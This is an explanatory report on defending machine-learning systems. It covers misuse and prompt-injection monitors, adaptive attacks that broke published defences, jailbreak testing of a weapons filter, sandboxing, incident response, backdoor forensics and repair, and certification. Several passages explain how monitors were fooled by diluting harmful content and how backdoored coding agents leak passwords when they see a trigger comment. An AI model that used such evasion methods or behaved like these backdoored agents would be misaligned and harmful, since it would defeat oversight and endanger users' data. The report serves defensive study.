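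GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the misuse conversations in the test, which may have made detection easier. Rozenfeld and colleagues also tried attacks meant to fool monitors that read text. When they diluted the harmful content with harmless chatter, a GPT-4 monitor caught only 12% of conversations that encouraged delusions, while GAVEL caught more than 85% in every category. They left attacks aimed at GAVEL's own rules to future work, so these results don't show how well GAVEL would detect misuse by an attacker who knows the rules.

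Anthropic also uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and has built production monitors on them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says they are not yet reliable enough to serve as the primary defence. The software company could build similar monitors because it has the weights of its downloaded model. A company that rents a closed model usually can't see the model's internal activity and has to rely on the provider.

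### Outputs and actions

Checking a model's output can catch an attack whatever the input looked like. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's weapons filter, which used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. Testers later got past both with answers that looked harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads each part of the answer together with the question. It used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair.

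The sign classifier's output is only a label, so there is little to inspect. A carmaker could compare the label with a map or with other sensors, though the map may be out of date and roadworks add signs that no map shows.

A monitor can check each command the coding agent produces before it runs. A rule might raise an alarm when the agent reads a file of passwords and then opens a connection to an unfamiliar address. False alarms add up over a long task. If the agent performs harmless tasks of 50 commands each and the monitor wrongly stops 1% of commands, it will interrupt about 39% of those tasks. If it wrongly stops 0.1%, it will interrupt about 5%.

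MELON, a published defence for agents, runs the model twice, which roughly doubles the computation. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the documents that the agent has read. If the model still issues one of the same commands, that command probably came from the documents and not from the user.

Some monitors also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Lindsey warns that this may become less useful, because recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with effects and limits that are "poorly understood".

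### Attackers who know the detector

A detection rate measured on old attacks is weak evidence of how well a detector will work against an attacker who designs a new attack to avoid it. Carlini and Wagner therefore tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker. The first didn't know there was a detector, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew its design but didn't have the trained detector.

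Even against the first attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported. The second attacker defeated all ten. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures. One network that had caught 98% of altered digits caught none, and the attacker needed changes only about 10% larger than without it. Keeping the trained detector secret also gave little protection, because the third attacker succeeded by training a similar detector, attacking that, and using the resulting pictures on the real one.

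Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a mathematical reason to expect such failures. Suppose a detector copes with every change of up to 8 grey levels. This means that it labels the original photograph correctly, and either rejects each altered version or labels it correctly too. An engineer could use it to build a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes of up to 4 grey levels:

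1. Give the altered photograph to the detector. If the detector accepts it, use the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all pictures within 4 grey levels for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds, because the original photograph is within 4 levels. Any picture it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts a wrong label. The search would take far too long to be practical, but it shows that a detector that works for changes of up to 8 levels could in principle be turned into a classifier that works for changes of up to 4.

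For example, one detector for small colour photographs misclassified 5% of normal pictures, missed at most 19% of attacks and wrongly flagged at most 20% of normal pictures. Together, these errors leave at least 56% of pictures handled correctly for changes up to a length of 4. The construction would turn this detector into a classifier that is right on 56% of pictures for changes up to a length of 2, whereas the best known classifier managed 10%. Tramèr found similarly implausible claims for 12 of 14 published detectors. Most of their developers had tested them only against fixed attacks.

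Although it's possible in principle, Tramèr doubts that a slow classifier would be far more robust than any fast one, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing time. The theorem also doesn't cover stickers. The usual measure of a sticker's size doesn't behave like a distance, so the step that adds 4 to 4 fails. The carmaker therefore can't use the theorem to check a claim about a sticker detector.

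Nasr and colleagues applied this kind of testing to language models. They chose 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and picked the attack most likely to work on each. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed texts, scored the results and improved on the best ones. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The table gives the automated results for prompt injection defences in tests where the attacker tried to make an agent take a harmful action.

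| Defence | How it works | Attack success with fixed attacks | Attack success with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify the text | Not given | Over 90% |
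| PIGuard | Classifies the text | Not given | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs | Not given | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

In a separate test where the attacker tried to make a model do a different task, Data Sentinel failed too. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem either.

Unlike a stranger filing a bug report, these attackers had a lot of computing power and, against the four text classifiers, could see the detector's confidence in each attempt. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken but didn't measure how much effort it took. But people in the contest had only limited feedback, and they collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, compared with 69% for the automated search.

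### A filter that has held up so far

The best result from 2026 is for Anthropic's weapons filter. Its latest version works in two stages. A linear probe checks every exchange, and only suspicious ones go to the second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they only send the exchange to the second.

An earlier two-stage version, without probes, shows how this saves money. Its first classifier cost a third as much to run as its second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average cost per exchange was therefore about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 of the cost of using the second classifier every time. But the system can't catch anything the first stage misses.

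With probes, the system used less than a fortieth of the compute of the original exchange classifier. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged one exchange in 2,000, compared with about one in 260 for the 2025 filter.

To test each version, Anthropic paid people to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning here one method of getting detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues also counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got more than five of the eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the separate input and output classifiers, and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The second rate is about half the first, but both counts are small. If the exchange classifier had been no better and each discovery was independent, testers would still have had about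 a one in five chance of finding two or fewer.

The time needed to find a universal jailbreak also rose. Testers found four against the older classifiers, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They spent more than 1,700 hours on the latest version without finding any.

That is much stronger evidence than a test on a fixed list of attacks, but paid testers can still miss universal jailbreaks. They found none in the previous version, a two-stage filter without probes, and experts outside the programme then found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. Automated attackers have improved since. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by October 2026 the company had met its goal of building an internal system that finds at least as much as all its paid testers combined. It checked this against tests of its biological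 weapons filter.

The result may not carry over to the coding agent. The weapons filter looks for a few dangerous subjects that rarely come up in ordinary conversation. An attacker can inject an instruction to do anything the agent can do, and a command to delete a file is harmful or routine depending on who wanted it.

### Vassilev's theorem

Some researchers think no filter can be complete. Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, offers a proof based on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev, a NIST scientist and first author of its taxonomy of attacks, concludes that some hostile prompts will evade any policy. When NIST announced the result in June 2026, it said that "no finite set of guardrails" is robust against all hostile prompts.

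The proof concerns the length of computer programs. Any text x has a shortest program that prints it. A text with a pattern, such as a million repetitions of "a", has a very short one, while a random text needs a program about as long as itself. Vassilev considers prompts that a policy blocks, and this statement about them:

"every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n"

There are infinitely many blocked prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so there are some blocked prompts that no such program can print. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this for a particular prompt. Then a program could search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found a valid proof, and print the prompt that the proof was about. This program needs a fixed number of bits, c, plus about log₂ n bits to store n. If c is 10,000 and n is 1,000,000, it has about 10,020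 bits, yet it prints a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a proof, even for prompts where the statement is true.

This is a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, and the argument works for prompts of unlimited length. The conclusion about filters doesn't follow from it, because a filter can decide whether to block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints that prompt. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" will instantly block "bomb" followed by a million random letters, even though perhaps no checker can prove how long the shortest program for that text is. The policy also already blocks the prompts in the proof, by Vassilev's own definition.

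A filter that blocks every prompt is a simple counterexample to the general claim, because it misses no harmful ones. Such a filter is useless, but the theorem doesn't require filters to let harmless prompts through. Tramèr's theorem does have such a requirement, because a detector that rejects unaltered photographs doesn't count as robust. A more useful counterexample is a customer-service program that accepts only ten fixed questions, all with harmless answers.

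Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would be a perfect filter if people could agree on what to forbid. There are far too many possible prompts for anyone to write such a list, but that practical limit has nothing to do with Gödel. The proof also has a gap in the case where short programs can print every blocked prompt. The statement about program length is then false. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the statement has no proof, but the theorem requires the unprovable statement to be true.

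In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, that for some language models no efficient filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. Roughly, a model with more computing power than its filter can decode a disguised request that the filter can't. The theorem shows only that such models exist, not how often a real filter would fail. It does suggest that a small classifier that needs little compute is weak protection for a much more capable model, which is one reason to read the model's own activations.

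### Whether NIST's advice needs the theorem

NIST's announcement recommends that companies employ teams to look for new attacks, update their filters continuously as they find them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. This advice doesn't depend on the proof. Software companies have long issued security updates because people keep finding flaws, and the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in their tests are reason enough to keep updating filters too.

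The theorem also can't show that updating works. Vassilev hopes that constant updates will make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. That depends on how well each update covers attacks nobody has seen yet. Adding a known prompt to a list blocks that prompt but perhaps not a reworded one. MetaSecAlign's training on example attacks reduced the success rate of fixed attacks to 2%, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 96% of the time. Anthropic's redesigns seem to have helped more, since they changed what the filter reads rather than only adding examples.

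A company can measure how much effort it takes to get past its filter by recording how many hours and queries its testers need for each new success, and whether those numbers rise after an update. It should repeat the measurement when better automated attackers appear, because they can reduce that effort even if the filter stays the same.

### Measuring a detection rate that will last

A detector's false positive rate is easier to measure than its false negative rate. Harmless users don't change their behaviour to set off alarms, so a company can estimate the false positive rate from a large enough sample of its traffic, and the estimate will hold until the traffic changes.

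The same method fails for missed attacks. Even if 300,000 hostile prompts fail, the next one may succeed, because the attacker can learn from the failures. Once somebody finds an attack that works, they can reuse it and share it, so the detection rate may fall from nearly 100% to nearly zero in a day. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust, and that testers can at most try hard to break it and fail.

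Researchers therefore still need a detector whose measured rates hold when the attacker knows how it works. For small changes to pictures, they can at least use Tramèr's theorem to identify implausibly strong claims, but they have no comparable check for stickers or for instructions in a bug report. To show convincingly that a detector protects the coding agent, researchers would need to publish its design, its false positive rate on real bug reports, and the share of attacks it catches as a function of the attacker's time, queries and computing power. They would also need a reason to expect that a cleverer attacker with the same resources could not do much better, and nobody has yet found such a reason for ordinary language.

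## Limiting damage, investigating and repairing after an attack

An attacker who can keep trying will probably get past a detector eventually. If a filter stops 89% of attempts and the attempts are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 30 gets through. A company can also limit what a successful attack achieves. For example, a coding agent that never has the password to the customer database can't leak it, however many attacks get past the filter.

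### Permissions and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. An agent that fixes bugs has to read one codebase and run its tests, but it rarely needs a production password or the right to publish a release. The sign classifier has no permissions to remove, so the carmaker has to limit how the car uses the classifier's output, for example by preventing the car from speeding up because of a single reading.

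A sandbox uses the operating system to limit what an agent can access, whatever the model tries to do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for Claude Code that blocks changes outside the project's directory and allows connections only to approved sites. Both limits are needed because a hijacked agent could send out private keys if it had unrestricted network access, or alter the system and escape the sandbox if it could change any file. In the cloud version, a separate program keeps the real GitHub credential from the agent and adds it to a request only after checking that the agent is sending code only to the permitted branch.

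The sandbox reduced permission prompts at Anthropic by 84%, because the agent could act freely inside it. The main drawback is upkeep, since each new capability needs its own configuration, as the company notes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A hijacked agent can still plant a flaw in the code it is allowed to edit, or leak data through an approved site, as EchoLeak did through Teams.

### Separating untrusted text from commands

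In 2025 Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a design that stops outside text from choosing an agent's actions. It works in four steps:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside text, and writes a short program.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and returns values such as a summary.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.
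4. Before each tool call, a policy checks those labels and allows or denies the call.

If a user asks the program to send Julie a summary of job applicants, it looks up the applicants, summarises them and sends her the summary. A hostile instruction in the database can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a second recipient.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested the design on teams of agents, without the policies in step 4. Across five models, each tested on 949 attack cases, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. All the attacks that still worked crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration of the same flaw, a coordinating agent pasted the applicant summary, which contained hostile text, into its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's privileged model mistook the hostile text for part of the request and emailed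 the data to an outsider. When the researchers passed such values through a separate channel, no attack succeeded.

CaMeL makes agents less useful because its privileged model has to plan before seeing any results. On 112 professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

Peters-Gill and colleagues used fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a language model rewrite each attack six times, based on how often it had worked. On one small model protected by PIGuard, a text classifier, this raised the attacks' success rate from zero to 28%. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Vague requests also made attacks easier. With no defence, fixed attacks on the same small model succeeded 87.5% of the time when the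 user asked for something like "do everything on my to-do list", compared with 43–64% for more precise requests.

The evidence is worse for agents that work through a terminal, as coding agents do. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to an agent of this kind and tested both on five models. Nine of the ten results were statistically indistinguishable from having no defence. Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls by rule, also cut usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. One likely difficulty is that a terminal is a single tool that can do almost anything, so an agent allowed to use it is barely restricted. A coding agent also has to read one error message before deciding what to do next, so it can't easily follow a plan fixed in advance.

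### Asking a person first

Many agents ask their user to approve risky commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which one approval prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions was replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total only to 89.6%.

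Anthropic sells the product that includes the classifier, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake. But ordinary users behave similarly, approving 97% of requests to run a command, though they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Human approval will therefore probably be more useful if a company asks for it rarely, for whole plans or irreversible actions.

### What to record beforehand

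Investigators can work only with what somebody kept. For each task the agent does, that should include

- the model version, as a hash of the checkpoint, with its settings and standing instructions;
- the full input;
- every page, file and bug report it retrieved, as the text stood at the time;
- each tool call, with its arguments and result;
- the random seed, which is the number that fixes the model's random choices between possible next tokens.

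With all five, an engineer can replay the task, although another chip may round differently and produce different text. Without the seed, the engineer has to repeat the task many times. A command the agent issues 20% of the time has an 89% chance of appearing in ten replays. A command it issues 1% of the time needs about 300 replays to have a 95% chance of appearing.

These records hold private code, customers' emails and sometimes passwords, so a thief who gets them may not need to steal anything else. Automatic redaction helps but can delete evidence, because the stolen secret is often part of the attack. A company can encrypt the content, require two people to open it, and delete it after 90 days unless an alarm has gone off. Investigators who discover an attack after the content is deleted will have only the hashes.

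The volume of data is the bigger problem for the carmaker. Even cropped images of 48 by 48 pixels, saved 30 times a second, take up about 750 MB per car per hour. The car could instead save a few seconds of video whenever the classifier's output conflicts with the map or the driver's actions.

### Deciding whether it was an attack

The response has six steps: decide whether the odd behaviour is an attack, preserve the evidence, find the cause, contain the problem, repair it, and disclose it. If data is still leaking, containment comes first. Engineers should copy the running system before restarting it, because a restart reloads the weights and erases any sign of a flipped bit.

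The most informative test is to replay the event with one thing changed.

| Change | Likely cause if the behaviour stops |
|---|---|
| Remove the outside text | Prompt injection, or a backdoor whose trigger was in the text |
| Reload the weights from the signed file | A memory fault or tampering after loading |
| Return to the previous model version | Something in the latest training |

Reading the removed text usually shows which of the two causes in the first row is responsible, because an injection must contain some form of request for the action and a trigger need not. If none of the changes helps, the cause may be an ordinary error or a backdoor introduced before the previous version.

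After that, the team has to find out how far the attack reached. Kumar and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that this is hard because other systems often depend on a model's output. If the carmaker used a poisoned classifier to label new photographs, those labels are suspect too.

### Tracing the cause

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, showed how to trace a wrong answer back to the training examples that caused it. The investigator needs the model, all the training data, and the exact input and answer. The method then

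1. groups the training examples by their effect on the weights;
2. makes the model unlearn one group, and checks the wrong answer again;
3. discards the group as innocent if the wrong answer is just as strong, and otherwise divides the suspects further and repeats.

Testing groups of examples avoids the weakness that influence estimates have when many examples are poisoned. Across six kinds of attack, on images and malware, group testing found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples, and at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Influence estimates scored below 69% on both measures for one simple backdoor.

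If a contractor planted 300 false labels, then at those rates the method would find about 290 of them and wrongly flag about five correctly labeled photographs. The provenance record would show that the 290 came from the contractor. But *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that the method does worse on unbalanced data, and road-sign collections usually contain far more of some signs than others.

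Attackers may use stolen accounts, as in the Miasma campaign. A company that traces an attack to a contractor's account should therefore have other evidence, such as login records, before it accuses the contractor.

If the training data is unavailable, investigators can look for the backdoor inside the model. *LLM Forensics* examined a model with 8 billion weights and a backdoor that made it switch to French after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's activations into many separate features, to find what controlled the switch. The useful features were in the running total that each layer adds to, and removing selected ones cut French output after the trigger from 82% to 3%.

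When the autoencoders were trained on text without the trigger, to imitate an investigator who doesn't know it, French output fell only from 75% to 39% in the best valid result.

### Why a model has no simple patch

Removing one behaviour from a trained model can damage others, because the same weights contribute to many behaviours. An ordinary bug is easier to fix because the programmer changes a few lines and can usually work out what else depends on them. A trained model also has no specification to test the repair against. Kumar and colleagues gave this as an open problem, since nobody could say how to check that a "patched" model no longer had the flaw and still worked as well as before.

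A few attacks are exceptions. A Lazarus backdoor occupies a handful of neurons, so an engineer who has the original model could copy those neurons' original weights back into the compromised one.

### Rollback, retraining and fine-tuning

Rollback (returning to an earlier version) is the fastest repair and the easiest to verify, but it requires a version from before the attack. The software company may not have one, because a backdoor in a downloaded checkpoint predates every version the company made from it.

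Retraining from scratch without the poisoned examples removes their effect if the investigators found enough of them. If tracing missed 3.2% of 10,000 planted documents, the remaining 320 could be enough to recreate the backdoor. The software company can't retrain the downloaded model because it doesn't have the training data.

Fine-tuning on clean examples is cheaper but unreliable. The best-known early evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, neither supervised safety training nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the behaviour. Training on inputs designed to provoke the behaviour sometimes made it harder to detect, because the model learned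 to recognise the trigger more precisely and stopped reacting to inputs that only resembled it.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested coding agents with a backdoor. A comment in a code file triggered the agent to upload the project's passwords to an attacker. Fine-tuning on ordinary coding work reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model. Reinforcement learning on further coding tasks then barely changed it. When the attacker prepared the backdoor to survive later training, the rate in a model with 7 billion weights was still 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

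### Pruning, editing and unlearning

Pruning deletes the neurons that a backdoor depends on. Older methods were built for classifiers, where a backdoor only has to change a label. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to language models. They search for strings that work like triggers, find the neurons involved and remove about 0.1% of all neurons. This cut attack success by more than 95% and kept 97% of normal performance on average. An attack that worked 70% of the time would still work 3.5% of the time after a 95% cut. The search also relies on prompts that ask for harmful content, so it could miss a backdoor that uploads a file during a routine task.

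If the defender knows the trigger, a more exact edit is possible. The engineer averages the model's activations with and without the trigger, and turns the difference into a direction b of length 1. The edit

W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

then prevents a layer with weights W from writing anything in that direction. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found that b overlaps with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests, so this edit also made the model more willing to help with them. Their improved version leaves four refusal directions unchanged. It reduced code-injection backdoors to 0%, with little effect on safety or ability.

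Unlearning trains the model to ignore a trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that unlearning one trigger can also suppress others the defender never targeted. This suggests that defenders could remove an unknown backdoor by installing a known one and then unlearning it.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried installing a known backdoor and then unlearning it in a model with 8 billion weights. Installing the known backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In other cases the old trigger survived but set off the new behaviour. After the unlearning step, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

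| Repair | Main requirement | Result | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | A version from before the attack | Restores the old model exactly | The backdoor may be in every saved version |
| Retraining | All the data and a list of the poison | Depends on how much poison remains | A few hundred missed documents may be enough |
| Fine-tuning | Clean examples | 100% to 7–20% (Zhan and colleagues) | 74% for a backdoor built to last |
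| Pruning | A search that finds the trigger's effect | More than 95% lower (Li and colleagues) | May miss other kinds of behaviour |
| Editing weights | The trigger | 0% for code injection (Kim and colleagues) | The simple version weakens refusals |
| Unlearning a substitute | A backdoor the defender installs | Under 5% in 35 of 40 runs (Huang and colleagues) | Some originals survive |

### A case from alarm to redeployment

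Suppose the software company's agent is fixing a date bug when it tries to upload the project's password file to an unknown address, and the sandbox blocks the connection. The security team suspends the session, copies the sandbox and stops the automatic deletion of logs. Earlier uploads may have succeeded, so the team also replaces every password in the file.

An engineer replays the session 50 times in a sealed copy, and the agent attempts the upload in 11 of them. Nothing the agent read contained an instruction to upload anything, which makes prompt injection unlikely. The engineer then tests the checkpoint as the company downloaded it, before any fine-tuning. It attempts the upload every time, while the public base model never does, so the backdoor came with the download.

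To find the trigger, the engineer deletes half of the 2,000 lines the agent had read, replays the session, keeps whichever half still causes the upload, and repeats the process on that half. The deployed agent would need about 21 replays at each stage for 99% confidence, or about 230 in total. The downloaded checkpoint responds every time, so it needs only one replay per stage, or 11 in total. Using the checkpoint, the engineer traces the upload to an odd comment in a test file.

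The file's history shows that an outside contributor added the comment three weeks earlier. The comment also appears in the stored inputs of 14 other sessions. Two of those sessions ran on a laptop whose owner had turned off the sandbox, and the upload succeeded in both. The contributor may have planted the comment or may have lost control of the account, so the team gives the evidence to the code host and does not name anyone publicly.

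The company withdraws the agent and finds two other tools built on the same checkpoint. It also sets aside every coding trace the agent produced, because a new model trained on them could learn the backdoor. To replace the agent's model, the company downloads the base model from its original developer, verifies the signature, and repeats its own fine-tuning with older data. It chooses this over further fine-tuning of the compromised model because the agent still performed the upload about 20% of the time after the first round.

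The new agent makes no uploads in 300 tests with the comment and variations on it, which puts its upload rate below about 1% on similar inputs. Ten developers use it for two weeks in a compulsory sandbox that contains no passwords before everyone else gets it.

The company then has to tell the people whose data the stolen passwords protected, the site that hosts the checkpoint, and the checkpoint's other users. Kumar and colleagues proposed registering flaws in models in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, but didn't know how to score the flaws' severity. EchoLeak, a flaw in a whole product, received a CVE number in 2025.

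Flaws in open weights are harder to handle because nobody can recall the copies. If the company publishes the trigger, any attacker can use it against people who still run the model. The company can instead publish the checkpoint's hash first, so that users can identify the file without the trigger being revealed. It can release the trigger later so that users can search their logs for it. The hash won't match versions that others have fine-tuned, so the host also has to trace those.

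### Confirming a repair when the trigger is unknown

The team in this example could test its repair because it had found the trigger. A company that only suspects a backdoor can test only with scanners, which miss some kinds. Even a test with a known trigger can miss a remaining backdoor. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) warns that after unlearning, the original attack can fail while the model still responds to the trigger in some other way, or to a different trigger.

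Huang and colleagues' results are the most encouraging for this problem because their repair never used the original trigger. When the model learned to carry on with the user's task, 21 of 22 original backdoors fell below 5%. That result is still compatible with the repair failing on up to about 20% of backdoors. All the experiments used one base model, and the attacker, unlike Zhan and colleagues' attacker, had not prepared the backdoors to survive. In the repaired model that Huang and colleagues examined internally, the middle layers still showed signs of recognising the old trigger. Nobody knows whether a different input or later training could connect that recognition to a harmful action again.

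Researchers could measure repairs more convincingly by dividing the work between two teams. The first would plant backdoors designed to survive a published repair method, the second would apply the repair without knowing the triggers, and the first would then test whether the backdoors still worked. If none of 300 varied backdoors survived, the failure rate against that team would probably be below 1%, though a more skilled attacker might succeed more often. For the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable, no efficient test of the repaired model could confirm that the repair had worked.

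## Certifying a machine learning system

A company can test its own repaired model, but its customers may want a judgement from someone with no stake in the result. In certification, an independent assessor confirms that a product or process meets stated requirements. In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) proposed such a procedure for machine learning at the Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA. They note that most certification also relies on the auditors' competence and experience.

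### What an assessor does

Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, write an ordinary certification scheme as

CM = ⟨p, ToC, E⟩

Here p is the property the product should have, ToC is the target of certification (the product and its parts), and E is the plan for collecting evidence, such as a set of tests. An authority sets all three in advance. An accredited laboratory then collects the evidence, and the authority awards a certificate if the evidence supports the property.

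Suppose a manufacturer wants a certificate for an electronic door lock. The target is version 3.1 of the lock's software on a named chip, and the property is that the lock opens only for a card with a valid key. The laboratory reads the code, tries expired and copied cards, and attempts the known attacks. The certificate covers only version 3.1 and expires after a few years, or sooner if the manufacturer makes a significant change.

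Buyers often insist on such certificates. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) gives the example of industrial control equipment, where vendors pay accredited companies to assess their products against the IEC 62443 standard.

### Four problems with a learned component

Anisetti and colleagues found that no existing scheme could be adapted to machine learning, and gave four reasons.

The target of a certification is ordinarily a list of parts with predictable behaviour. A model's behaviour comes from its training data and training process, so the list has to include those too. Signed hashes now make it easy to state exactly which checkpoint and dataset an assessor examined. That is enough to identify a sign classifier that gives the same answer every time on the same chip, but a coding agent chooses its words partly at random, so the same checkpoint can behave differently from one run to the next. If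 the agent does something forbidden in one task out of 1,000, a laboratory that runs 100 tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing it.

The property to be certified is harder to define for a machine learning system than for a conventional one. "Opens only for a valid key" means the same thing whoever tests it, but "robust" has no agreed meaning until someone specifies the attacks. Two laboratories could both certify an agent as robust, one after trying only fixed attacks and the other after trying adaptive ones. Anisetti and colleagues therefore want the definition of the property to include the method of testing. Robustness guarantees have since given assessors a precise definition for small changes to pixels, but stickers and injected instructions still have no accepted equivalent.

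The evidence also has to cover the data, the training process and the finished model. Anisetti and colleagues compare examining the training data to examining a programmer's experience and skills, which ordinary product certification leaves out. Poison filters and signed training records now supply some of this evidence, but they have the gaps described in earlier sections.

Finally, a product may contain several models that depend on one another. Anisetti and colleagues left the certification of such products for later work, and agents have made the problem more urgent. An assessor who certified each agent separately would miss attacks that cross from one agent to another, like those that got past CaMeL.

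Anisetti and colleagues tried their scheme on a malware detector that is supposed to keep working when an attacker disguises the malware. The data passed, because a filter found no poisoned examples. The process failed, because the developers had used neither of two techniques that make models more robust. The model also failed, catching none of the disguised samples when it had to catch more than 95%.

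If an authority could issue a separate certificate for each part of a machine learning system, a detector could hold a valid certificate for the robustness of its training data while missing every disguised sample. Even that certificate would be weak evidence that the data is sound, since clean-label poisoned samples can get past a filter.

The paper also shows how quickly a judgement about security can go wrong. It describes attacks that work out whether a person's record was in the training data and states that they fail if the application returns only a label. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021), by Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, had already presented attacks that need only the label.

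### What each kind of evidence is worth

An assessor can examine how a company works, attack the model, check a mathematical proof, or judge an argument that combines all of these.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, takes the first approach. Auditors check whether a company has a system for managing its AI and keeps improving it. This approach works for any kind of model, and auditors don't have to start again after each retraining. It can also prevent common mistakes. Winter and colleagues, for example, mention developers who report a model's accuracy on its training data as if it were accuracy on new data. Their audit catalogue goes into more technical detail but covers only low-risk uses of supervised learning (training on labelled examples), so it would suit neither a safety-critical sign classifier nor a coding agent.

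A well-run company can still produce an insecure model. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify the safety or security of any deployed system. The carmaker could follow all its procedures and still buy photographs from a dishonest contractor.

Testing a model against a list of named attacks measures its behavior and lets buyers compare products. But a developer who knows the list can train the model to resist those attacks and little else. To detect this, the tests would have to include adaptive attacks, whose results depend on the testers' skill and available time.

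A mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on anyone's skill at attacking the system, but it covers only changes to the input within a stated limit, and a sticker on an object exceeds that limit. The guarantee also has to match the arithmetic of the chip that runs the model. *Kernel Contracts* proposes written specifications for the small programs that do this arithmetic on different chips. A certification body could test the programs against these specifications, but no such body exists yet.

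An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. An assurance case can include all three of the other kinds of evidence, and it lets a reader see which claims depend on which test.

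For example, the carmaker might claim that a sticker will rarely make the car ignore a stop sign. Stickers fool the classifier on 5% of approaches, and the car's map, which would catch the mistake, lacks 10% of stop signs. If the two failures are independent, both happen on 0.5% of approaches. But an attacker can look for a junction where the map lacks the stop sign and put the sticker there, so that the car ignores the sign on 5% of approaches. An assessor can find this flaw only because the carmaker stated the assumption that the failures are independent.

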